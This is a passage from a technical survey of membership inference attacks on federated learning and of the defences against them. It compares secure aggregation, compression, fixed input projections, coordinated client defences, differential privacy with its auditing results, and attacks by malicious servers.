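Selecting entries at random also protects less over time. If a client sends a random 1% of the entries each round, there is a 63% chance that the server has seen any given entry at least once after 100 rounds.

The optional compression step in *ERIS* illustrates the same problem. Each client keeps a reference vector that tracks its typical update, and sends a compressed version of the difference between its current update and this reference. The reference starts at zero and changes only by a known multiple of what the client sends, so an aggregator that stores all of a client's messages can compute its shard of the client's reference. Fenoglio and colleagues found that compression reduced the attack's accuracy from 63.0% to 60.5% on the photos and from 70.6% to 69.6% on the news summaries, while shrinking uploads to 1% or less of their original size. Compression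 therefore saves a lot of bandwidth, but most of the privacy came from splitting the updates.

Withholding the most revealing entries should work better in principle, but it works badly in practice because the model's accuracy depends on the same entries. Fenoglio and colleagues tested PriPrune, which does this. On the photos, its mildest setting reduced the attack's accuracy from 68.5% to 65.7%, but it also reduced the model's accuracy from 35% to 26%. The strictest setting reduced the attack's accuracy to 54.9%, but the model then did no better than chance.

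### Training fewer weights

When clients train only small modules added to a frozen language model, the server receives far fewer numbers, but the ProjRes attack still worked. Its success depends on which weights the clients train.

ProjRes checks whether a candidate's input to a layer lies in the span of the inputs that produced the gradient. Jiang and Shen (2026), in *FISGuard*, remove the difference it looks for. They write the trainable change to a layer's weights as a product,

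$$\Delta W = UQ,$$

where $Q$ reduces the layer's input $x$ to a much shorter vector $Qx$ of $r$ numbers, and $U$ turns that into an output. Before training starts, the server runs public texts through the model, finds the $r$ directions in which their inputs are largest overall, and fixes $Q$ accordingly. Clients train and upload only $U$. Its gradient is a mixture of the short vectors, so the original inputs no longer appear in it directly.

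The earlier example with three-number inputs shows the effect. The batch contained $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$, and the candidate $(1, 1, 0)$ failed the test because it lay outside their plane. Suppose $Q$ keeps only the first two numbers of each input. The batch becomes $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which span every pair of numbers. The candidate becomes $(1, 1)$ and passes, as would any other candidate. When the gradient of $U$ fills all $r$ dimensions, every candidate has a distance of zero and ProjRes does no better than chance.

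To fill the $r$-dimensional space, the batch must supply at least $r$ independent vectors and the layer must have at least $r$ outputs. A very small batch may not fill it, and then the difference between members and non-members returns. A smaller $r$ makes the space easier to fill but discards more of the input.

Jiang and Shen tested the defence on BERT-Base and GPT-2 Large with three text collections and two kinds of trainable module, for 12 combinations. Each of the 30 clients took one local step per round on a batch of 16. The AUC of ProjRes was close to 0.5 in most combinations, and the models remained about as accurate as undefended ones.

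Jiang and Shen state that their guarantee covers only the score that ProjRes uses. The server still receives the gradient of $U$ and can compare its direction with the candidate's own gradient. It can also apply the update and measure the resulting model's loss on the candidate. After several local epochs, the loss attack may well be stronger, and fixing $Q$ does nothing to stop a model from memorising its records.

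### Sending something other than gradients or weights

Some federations share summaries of the data. *FedDyMem*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), trains detectors for faulty products and abnormal medical images using only normal images. Each client builds a memory bank, a set of feature vectors that describe what normal images look like. It shrinks the bank using weighted averages and uploads the result. The server groups the vectors from all clients into clusters and sends back a shared bank.

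Chen and colleagues report that attackers reconstruct images less faithfully from these reduced banks. The obvious membership attack is for a server that can run the client's feature extractor to compute a candidate image's features and measure their distance to the nearest vector in the bank. An unreduced bank could contain an exact match. Averaging makes the match less close, by an amount that depends on how many vectors go into each average and how similar they are. A rare image whose features are averaged with very few others is the most exposed.

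*Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) applies this kind of test to medical research. Institutions send summaries that describe the main patterns of variation across their donors' immune cells, and a coordinator merges them into one set of patterns. The attacker measures how much of a donor's data the released patterns fail to explain, and takes a small remainder as a sign of membership. This is much the same idea as ProjRes, but it doesn't use a gradient. The paper also points out that secure aggregation hides the messages between institutions but does not limit what the merged result reveals.

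### Clients that coordinate their defence

In many federations the clients can't choose the protocol, but some of them may know each other, such as hospitals under one administration. Bai and colleagues designed their defence, CoFedMID, for such a group. Clients that defend themselves alone can help an attacker identify more members at a low false-positive rate, a problem CoFedMID has to solve. When two of ten clients used HAMP, a method that makes models less confident, the AUC of *FedMIA* fell from 0.82 to 0.62, but its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% rose from 12.4% to 21.1%. Bai and colleagues explain that a defended client's records start to behave differently from those of undefended clients, and the server can use that contrast.

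CoFedMID limits how much each client trains on any one record. In every round, a coordinator assigns each client in the group a subset of the classes. The subsets overlap little and together cover all the classes. On CIFAR-100, a client starts with 50 of the 100 classes and ends with 20. To recover some accuracy, each client also brings back a few of the records it left out, choosing those that help the model most.

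The members also perturb their weights with noise that cancels in the weighted average. For example, if two clients with equally large datasets draw 0.3 and 0.1, they subtract the mean of 0.2 and add 0.1 and −0.1 to their weights. This resembles secure aggregation but is much weaker because, as the paper writes the formula, a client adds the same number to every weight it perturbs (the last 20% in the CIFAR-100 tests). A server that knows this could estimate the number by averaging the changes over those weights, and then subtract it.

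The table shows the results on CIFAR-100. Each cell gives the AUC, followed by the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Clients that defend | *FedMIA* | SeqMIA | Loss in model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 / 12.4% | 0.89 / 10.6% | – |
| 2 of 10 | 0.57 / 3.1% | 0.54 / 0.1% | 1 point |
| 5 of 10 | 0.51 / 0.5% | 0.59 / 0.7% | 3 points |
| All 10 | 0.54 / 0.5% | 0.69 / 0.6% | 4 points |

The class assignment provides most of the protection, so the removable noise matters less. With five defenders, the class assignment reduced the AUC of *FedMIA* to 0.51 without the other two components. The defence also worked on uneven data. On the most skewed split, it cut the TPR of *FedMIA* from 76% to 0.2%, although the AUC stayed at 0.66.

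Bai and colleagues also tried an attacker who recognises the group and attacks the average of its members' models, in which the noise has cancelled out. They conclude that the defence is robust, and the AUCs support this, but the TPRs are less reassuring. With five defenders, *FedMIA* found 5.4% of the members by attacking the averaged model, compared with 0.5% when it attacked the clients one at a time. Without any defence, the attack on the averaged model found only 1.5%. An operator who cares about the few most exposed people should also test against this attacker.

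### Linking and keeping updates

Many of the strongest attacks, including *FedMIA*, combine a series of updates from the same client. A server that couldn't tell which updates came from the same client would lose most of the benefit of combining them.

Removing clients' names does not stop the server from linking each client's updates across rounds. FedAvg needs each client's number of records to compute the weighted average, so the server can recognise a hospital that reports 4,217 records in every round. A distinctive mix of classes or vocabulary would also identify a client, as would its network address unless clients send their updates through an intermediary that mixes them. Unlinking works best with many similar clients that each take part a few times, as in cross-device training, but even then the server can test each update separately.

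Deleting updates after each round is easy and worth doing because it protects clients if someone later breaks into the server or the operator later decides to inspect the updates. It doesn't protect them from an operator who inspects updates as they arrive, and clients can't verify that the server has deleted anything. Even after deletion, everyone who took part still has access to the successive global models.

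Under secure aggregation, asking each client to join fewer rounds helps little if it also makes the group in each round smaller. Elkordy and colleagues derived a limit on a client's leakage that rises with the number of rounds the client joins and falls as the group size grows. In a run with 100 clients and 100 rounds, groups of 50 mean that a client joins 50 rounds on average, and its update is combined with 49 others each time. With groups of 10, it joins 10 rounds on average, and its update is combined with nine others. The limit for the entire run is nearly the same in both cases, but 4% to 9% higher with the smaller groups. Running fewer rounds overall with the same group size would lower it.

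In *ERIS*, Fenoglio and colleagues keep the assignment of shards to aggregators fixed unless an aggregator fails, because rotating the shards would gradually let each aggregator see every part of a client's updates.

### A server that alters the model

All of these protections weaken if the server doesn't follow the protocol. A server that alters the model it sends out can influence what the clients' updates contain, and summing those updates may no longer protect them. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed that a malicious server can get around secure aggregation however many clients take part, even if the cryptography is perfect. Clients can make this harder by comparing a short fingerprint of the model they received with those of other clients, and by checking that the architecture and the frozen weights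 are the ones they agreed to. They can also refuse to take part in groups below a minimum size. The stricter version of the protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues has clients register their identities publicly, so that the server can't invent participants, and sign the list of those who remain in the round. With trusted hardware, clients can verify which program will open their updates. None of these checks reveals whether a model sent to all clients was designed to make their records easier to recover.

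For a server that does follow the protocol, the table lists what each choice leaves visible.

| Choice | What the server can still see |
|---|---|
| No protection | Every client's update in every round, and the global models |
| Secure aggregation | The sum of the updates, the global models and the list of participants |
| Several aggregators | For each aggregator, one part of every client's update, and the global models if it is also a client |
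| Trusted hardware | The same as with secure aggregation, plus any timing or memory patterns that depend on the updates |
| Compressed updates | The entries each client sends, which cover more of the model as rounds accumulate |
| Training few weights | The complete update to those weights, and a working model for each client |
| Fixed input projection (*FISGuard*) | The update to the output mapping, and a working model for each client |
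| Reduced memory banks (*FedDyMem*) | Averaged features of each client's images |
| Coordinated defence (CoFedMID) | Each client's perturbed weights, and the group's average without the noise |
| Unlinked updates | Every update without a name, and any traits that identify its sender |

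## Adding noise, and hiding the intermediate steps

Changing what the server receives makes the known attacks harder, but a better attack may still succeed. Differential privacy adds random noise during training to limit what any attacker can learn, even one who knows all the other records and uses a method nobody has invented yet. Researchers have worked out limits both for observers who see every training step and for observers who see only the final weights. Comparing the two helps to measure how much privacy a client gains by hiding its gradients.

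Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record. A training method $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of things an attacker might observe,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means the record hardly changes what the attacker sees. The second number, $\delta$, allows a tiny chance of failure, usually far below one divided by the number of records.

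The definition directly limits membership inference. Let $S$ contain every observation that leads the attacker to answer "member". The probability of landing in $S$ is the TPR if the candidate is in the data and the FPR if it isn't, so

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta .$$

Applying the definition to the answer "non-member" gives a second limit, $1 - \text{FPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}(1 - \text{TPR}) + \delta$. The table combines both limits, with $\delta$ set to 0. The last column is for an attacker who initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the candidate is in the data. Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023) use this example in *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* to explain what an $\varepsilon$ of 5 means.

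| $\varepsilon$ | Highest possible AUC | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR | A 10% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.7% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 20% | 69% |
| 5 | 0.993 | 99.3% | 94% |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 99.996% | 99.96% |

An $\varepsilon$ of 1 gives a strong privacy guarantee, while an $\varepsilon$ of 10 allows an almost perfect attack. Real attacks are usually much less successful than the guarantee allows.

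### Clipping and noise

The standard method for neural networks is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Each step works as follows.

1. Compute the gradient $u_i$ of every record in the batch separately.
2. Clip each gradient. If it is longer than a fixed length $C$, shrink it to length $C$ without changing its direction.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry of the sum.
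4. Divide by the batch size $B$ and take an ordinary step.

In symbols, with $b_t$ for the batch and $Z_t$ for the noise,

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{B}\Big(\sum_{i \in b_t} u_i \min\big(1, C/\|u_i\|\big) + Z_t\Big).$$

Without clipping, an unusual record could have a gradient too large for any fixed amount of noise to hide. After clipping, one record can move the sum by at most $C$. An attacker who knows all the other gradients can subtract them and project the remainder onto the direction of the candidate's gradient. A member shifts this projection by at most $C$ and the noise in it has standard deviation $\sigma C$, so the averages for members and non-members are at most $1/\sigma$ standard deviations apart.

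Andrew and colleagues calculate that a single noisy sum needs a $\sigma$ of 4.22 for an $\varepsilon$ of 1, 1.54 for an $\varepsilon$ of 3 and 0.54 for an $\varepsilon$ of 10, with $\delta$ at one in a million. At these noise levels, the best attack on the sum has an AUC of 0.57, 0.68 and 0.90 respectively. These are well below the limits in the table because $\varepsilon$ must also cover rare values of the sum that reveal far more than a typical one.

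Privacy loss accumulates over training. If a record is in every batch and the attacker sees all $T$ noisy sums, the separation grows to $\sqrt{T}/\sigma$, so 100 steps need ten times as much noise as one to keep the same separation. Adding up the $\varepsilon$ of each step gives totals far above 10,000 for accurate networks, while a more careful method proves totals below 10 for the same training, according to *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021).

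Part of that improvement comes from choosing batches at random and keeping the choice secret. If each step uses a secret, random 1% of the records, the attacker doesn't know whether the candidate was included, and a small $\varepsilon$ per step shrinks roughly a hundredfold. A federated server picks the clients itself, so choosing clients at random doesn't provide this benefit against the server, but a client's secret random choice of its own records does.

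### Who adds the noise

The guarantee covers only what an observer sees after the noise is added. In DP-FedAvg, a common private version of FedAvg, the server clips each client's update, averages the updates and then adds noise. This protects clients from each other and from users of the finished model, but not from the server, which receives every update without noise.

To limit what the server can learn, clients must add noise before they send anything, either to the gradients during local training or to the finished update. Each client then needs enough noise to hide its own contribution. If that takes a standard deviation of 10 per weight and there are 100 clients, the noise has a standard deviation of 100 in the sum of the updates and 1 in their average.

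Secure aggregation greatly reduces the noise each client needs to add. If the server sees only the sum of 100 clients' updates, each client can add noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the sum still has noise of 10. The average then has noise of only 0.1. This reduction depends on the other clients keeping their noise secret. If half of them tell the server what they added, the remaining noise in the sum drops to about 7.

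A second server can also add the noise to updates while they stay encrypted. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (2026) does this with encryption that allows calculations on numbers without decrypting them. Even the clients can't read their own updates unless all of them agree to decrypt, and only the second server knows the noise. The paper's analysis concludes that noise from a server that doesn't collude gives stronger protection, but clients have to trust the server not to collude.

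### Protecting a record or a whole client

The datasets $D$ and $D'$ can differ in one record or in everything one client holds. For phones, protecting the whole client makes sense because each phone usually belongs to one person. For hospitals, the aim is usually to protect each patient, and the hospital's participation may already be public. A guarantee for single records is weaker for a patient who has several. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 per record, the guarantee for a patient with four scans has an $\varepsilon$ of up to 4.

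Protecting a whole client is hard when a federation has few clients. The noise must hide one client's entire clipped update, and averaging over five clients reduces that noise only fivefold. In a model with a million weights and a $\sigma$ of 1, the noise in the average would typically be 200 times as long as the longest possible average update. With 1,000 clients, the noise would be about as long as that update. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that client-level noise made training diverge in a federation of five organisations.

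FedAvg clients send fewer messages than FedSGD clients, but that doesn't by itself give better privacy at the same accuracy. In the digit experiment by McMahan and colleagues, an average client sent about 63 gradients under FedSGD and about two sets of weights under FedAvg. For the same client-level guarantee over the whole run, each FedSGD message needs about $\sqrt{63/2}$, or 5.6, times as much noise relative to its clipped length. But FedSGD also spreads its training over more messages, and independent noise partly cancels out. If every update had the full clipped length and pointed the same way, the total noise would be the same fraction of the total movement under both algorithms.

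### What hiding the steps is worth

Suppose a FedAvg client runs DP-SGD on its own records and sends only its final weights. Standard accounting computes $\varepsilon$ as if the client had sent every noisy gradient. The true leakage can't be higher than this $\varepsilon$, since the server could compute the final weights from the gradients, but it may be lower.

A model with one weight shows when hiding the intermediate steps helps. The client takes 100 steps, each adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and each use of the candidate record shifts the weight by 1. The attacker knows everything else, and the other records' gradients don't depend on the weight. If the client uses the record $m$ times, an attacker who sees every step can combine $m$ separate measurements to separate the cases with and without the record by $\sqrt{m}$ standard deviations. An attacker who sees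 only the final weight gets a total shift of $m$ against noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100} = 10$, so the separation is $m/10$ standard deviations.

| Times the client uses the record | Separation, every step visible | Separation, final weight only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |

Hiding the steps lowers the AUC for a record used once from 0.76 to 0.53. It doesn't lower the AUC for a record used at every step, because the shifts add up as fast as the evidence would if the steps were visible. In this example, hiding the steps can therefore help a client a lot if it makes one pass in small batches, but not if it always trains on all its records in one batch.

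*Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (Feldman, Mironov and colleagues, 2018) proved a general version of the first row. The theorem covers convex losses, such as those of linear and logistic regression, whose graphs have no separate valleys. If such a loss is also smooth and the learning rate is small enough, a gradient step on the same record never moves two models further apart. So if the candidate record has shifted the weights slightly, later steps can't enlarge the shift, and each adds fresh noise that helps to hide it.

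In the theorem, training uses $n$ records one at a time, in one pass. If $L$ is the greatest possible length of a gradient, the leakage about the record in position $t$ is at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{n+1-t}\cdot\frac{2L^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is here the standard deviation of the noise itself. The leakage is measured as a Rényi divergence, which is a distance between probability distributions, and $\alpha$ sets which version of it applies. With 100 records, the limit for the first one is a hundredth of the limit for the last one. The last record gets no benefit because no later noise covers it.

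*From Noisy Fixed-Point Iterations to Private ADMM for Centralized and Federated Learning* (2023) summarises this as a privacy loss of $\varepsilon$ that falls to about $\varepsilon/k$ when an observer sees only the model $k$ steps later. Other papers give a slower fall, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, because they measure the loss differently. For normally distributed noise, Rényi divergence grows with the square of the separation. In the example, the separation fell tenfold over 100 steps, so the divergence fell a hundredfold.

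Feldman and colleagues note that their theorem requires intermediate models to stay secret, which rules out sharing intermediate updates as federated learning normally does. But a FedAvg client keeps its local steps secret between messages, so the theorem can apply within one round if the loss is convex and the client adds noise at every local step. The server sees the model again at the end of each round, and the leakage adds up across rounds. Feldman and colleagues also suggest training on public records last, so that noise from later steps masks every private record. A client could do the same at the end of each round.

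### Why the gain may vanish in neural networks

Neural network losses aren't convex, so two models that start close together can move far apart during training. Later training may then amplify a record's trace faster than the noise hides it.

*It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) gives an extreme example in which the final weight reveals as much as all the steps together. At each step, the specially designed loss function calculates how strongly the new noisy value suggests that the candidate is in the data. It adds the result to a running total in the higher digits of the weight, where the noise is too small to disturb it. An attacker who sees only the final weight can read off this total and use it to perform the best possible test on the whole sequence.

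Clipping limits how much one record can change the model, so the construction spreads the change over ten billion records that are all zero. Annamalai trained the model 10,000 times, half with the candidate included, and measured an $\varepsilon$ that matched the standard accounting at each level from 1 to 10. This rules out any theorem that hiding the intermediate steps improves privacy for every loss function. Annamalai leaves open whether ordinary networks behave this way.

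*Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2024) studies a setting closer to ordinary training. The attacker chooses a gradient in advance rather than planting a record to produce it, puts the full clipped length on a single weight, and afterwards checks how far that weight has moved. In networks with many weights, the real records barely move any one of them, so the planted signal stands out.

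Cebere and colleagues trained two image networks on CIFAR-10 for 250 steps and inserted this gradient at every step. The leakage from the final weights alone matched the limit for an observer who sees every intermediate model. On a housing model with only 68 weights, the attacker first had to simulate the training to find a weight that hardly moved, and the leakage then nearly reached the limit. They conclude that hiding intermediate models gives no extra guarantee to a record used at every step, which agrees with the last row of the table above.

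When they inserted the gradient only at every fifth or every 25th step, the attack fell short of the limit, and the gap grew with the interval. To test whether a stronger attacker could close this gap, they let the attacker design the loss as well. In this test, the record appears only in the first step. In every later step, the other records' gradients are as large as clipping allows, and they move the weight in a direction that depends on which side of a threshold it is on. A small initial difference can therefore persist despite the noise.

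When the batch was large compared with the noise, the pushes were strong enough to preserve the difference completely, so hiding the steps did not reduce the leakage. Some of the difference disappeared when the batch was small compared with the noise, but the leakage levelled off above zero however many steps followed. With a convex loss, it would have kept falling. Cebere and colleagues point out that Annamalai's example implicitly assumes a large batch and so misses the case in which hiding the steps may help.

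These attackers are stronger than most real ones. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that the most realistic attacker sees only the final weights and can alter records but not gradients. That describes someone who downloads a published model. A federated server sees the model after every round, which is more than this attacker sees but less than one who sees every step.

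A client that trains a neural network may leak less by sending only its final weights than by sending every noisy gradient, especially if it uses small batches and few passes. But no general theorem justifies claiming a smaller $\varepsilon$ for doing so.

### Measuring leakage with and without the steps

An audit estimates how much a private training method really leaks. The auditor trains many models with and without a candidate record, runs an attack, and calculates the smallest $\varepsilon$ that would allow the observed error rates:

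$$\hat\varepsilon = \text{the larger of}\quad \log\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}} \quad\text{and}\quad \log\frac{1-\text{FPR}-\delta}{1-\text{TPR}} .$$

These are the two earlier limits on the TPR and FPR, solved for $\varepsilon$. A strong attack gives a value close to the guaranteed $\varepsilon$. A low value may mean the training is safer than its guarantee, or only that the attack was weak.

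In 2021, Nasr and colleagues audited models trained with DP-SGD against increasingly powerful attackers. The guarantees differ between the rows below, so each measured value is best compared with the guarantee beside it.

| What the attacker can do | Guaranteed $\varepsilon$ | Measured $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Query the final model about an ordinary CIFAR-10 photo | 4 | 0.31 |
| Plant one crafted purchase record and see every intermediate model | 2 | 0.25 |
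| Plant a new crafted purchase record at every step and see every intermediate model | 2 | 0.37 |
| Insert a crafted gradient and see every intermediate model | 1 | 0.3 |
| Also choose the whole dataset | 4 | 3.6 |

The measured values of $\varepsilon$ are conservative. In the first row, the attack found 1.7% of members at an FPR of 0.2%, which would give an $\varepsilon$ of about 2.1 if those rates were exact. But with only 1,000 trials, the true FPR could have been as high as 1%, and allowing for such errors lowers the estimate to 0.31.

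An attacker with a crafted record did only slightly better with all the intermediate models than with the final model alone. However, this attacker used only the average or highest loss on the record during training, and didn't look for the record's gradient in the change from one model to the next. The two attackers in the last rows did examine those changes, and one of them nearly reached the limit. The audit therefore shows that a series of losses adds little to the final loss, but leaves open whether a series of gradients would add more.

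Andrew and colleagues found a much larger difference when they examined the updates themselves. They added 1,000 artificial clients to a federation that trained a next-word model with 4.1 million weights. Each artificial client sent a random vector, scaled to the clipping length, in place of a real update. An attacker measured the cosine between this vector and either the final model or each round's combined update, taking the highest value across rounds in the latter case. Training lasted 2,048 rounds, with 167 clients per round, and each client took part once.

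The table includes a second experiment, on handwritten characters, in which clients took part about five times.

| Task | Guaranteed $\varepsilon$ | Estimate from all combined updates | Estimate from the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | None (clipping only) | 45,800 | 4.60 |
| Next word | 300 | 382 | 1.97 |
| Next word | 100 | 89.4 | 1.18 |
| Next word | 30 | 2.69 | 0.57 |
| Characters | 33.8 | 17.9 | 1.20 |
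| Characters | 12.0 | 1.50 | 0.74 |

The one-weight example explains most of the difference. At a guaranteed $\varepsilon$ of 100, the noise in a round is about a tenth of the clipping length, so an artificial client stands out by about ten standard deviations. In the final model, the same vector is combined with noise from 2,048 rounds, which divides the separation by about 45, to 0.22 standard deviations, giving an AUC of 0.56. The final model leaked much more when the same client took part in two, four or eight rounds, as the example also predicts.

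One of these estimates, 382, is above the guaranteed maximum of 300. The estimates for the final model may also be too low for real clients. Later training does nothing to preserve a random vector, which is unrelated to the task, but other clients' records may reinforce a real client's effect on the model. Andrew and colleagues warn that their estimate isn't a formal limit on leakage.

The two columns compare someone who sees every combined update, such as a server under secure aggregation, with someone who sees only the finished model. Neither describes a server that receives each client's update separately. The server in DP-FedAvg adds the noise itself, so it could spot an artificial client at once. Clients share changes in weights in both columns. The difference between the columns measures the value of hiding rounds, but FedAvg hides only the steps within a round.

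Even this modest protection reduced the next-word model's accuracy, from 25.3% without noise to 23.1% at a guaranteed $\varepsilon$ of about 94 and 20.6% at about 29.

### The price in a genomics test

In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a contest in which teams attacked federated models trained on genetic data. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (Bertoli, 2026) describes the entry that scored highest overall in membership inference. Four clients trained models to predict the seed colour of soybean plants from 125,767 gene variants. The attacker was a server that could query each client's model, with help from one client that revealed its own records. The clients added noise during local training, so it did protect them from the server.

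The attacker had to say which client, if any, had trained on each of 73 records. Bertoli's attack combined the outputs of seven simpler attacks with the model's loss. Guessing would have been right about 26% of the time.

| Protection | Correct answers | Members found at up to 1% FPR: combined attack / loss attack |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 53.4% | 46% / 92% |
| $\varepsilon = 200$ | 38.4% | 31% / 0% |
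| $\varepsilon = 10$ | 24.7% | 0% / 0% |

The last column comes from a separate test on the colluding client, which had only 13 members and 103 non-members, so each member found adds almost eight percentage points. At an $\varepsilon$ of 200, the loss attack found no members, but the combined attack still found four of the 13. An operator who tested only the loss attack would have concluded that the model was safe.

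An $\varepsilon$ of 200 guarantees practically nothing, since $e^{200}$ has 87 digits. The drop in the attack's success therefore applies only to the attacks tested. The noise may not be the only cause of the drop, because the private models also used a different optimiser and normalised data differently inside the network, and both changes could affect how closely a model fits its training records.

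Bertoli measured how noise affected accuracy in a separate simulation with 50 rounds and 1, 5 or 20 local epochs. Without noise, accuracy was about 93%. At an $\varepsilon$ of 200, it was between 83% and 85% with 1 or 5 local epochs and just under 80% with 20. At an $\varepsilon$ of 10, training failed, and accuracy ended between 16% and 47%, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four colours. A model that has learned almost nothing has little to leak, so the fact that the attacks failed at this level isn't evidence that noise can protect a useful model.

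The attack scores come from models that clients had trained for 100 epochs. Bertoli warns that training for this long favours the attacker because it makes the models overfit, and that real federations use far fewer local epochs. The accuracy figures come from models with much shorter local training, so an operator can't combine the two sets of results to work out how much privacy a defence gains for each point of accuracy lost.

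### Noisy data and a server that cheats

Clients can also add noise to the records themselves before training. Under this form of local differential privacy, any two records must look similar after noise is added, so the noise must hide a record's content as well as its presence. *Theoretically Unmasking Inference Attacks Against LDP-Protected Clients in Federated Vision Models* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) analyses how well this defends against a server that breaks the protocol.

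The server plants a detector for the candidate record $z$ in two layers of the model. For an input $x$, the detector computes

$$\max\big(\tau - \|x - z\|_1,\ 0\big),$$

where $\|x - z\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two records. The result is positive only if $x$ is within a distance $\tau$ of the candidate. If no record in the batch is that close, the gradient of one particular bias is exactly zero. The server needs to check only that one number.

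Noise can defeat the detector by moving the candidate out of range or by moving another record into it. Let $P$ be the probability that the noise moves a record out of its own neighbourhood, $n$ the number of records and $K$ the number of values a noisy record can take. Nguyen and colleagues prove that

$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \ge 1 - \frac{n+K-1}{K-1}\,P .$$

With 100 records, 10,001 possible values and a $P$ of 10%, the server identifies membership correctly at least 95% of the time on an equal mix of members and non-members. To weaken the attack, the client has to add enough noise to push most records out of their neighbourhoods, which also distorts the data it trains on. In tests on image models, the attack still worked well at noise levels that considerably reduced the models' accuracy.

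None of this breaks the guarantee of differential privacy, which also holds against a malicious server. If a record's total $\varepsilon$ over all of training is 1, no server can guess its membership correctly more than 73% of the time on an equal mix of members and non-members. But the client has to enforce that limit itself. Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Active Membership Inference Attack under Local Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* that clients have too little data to choose a suitable $\varepsilon$ and usually rely on the server to supply the value and the method for adding noise.
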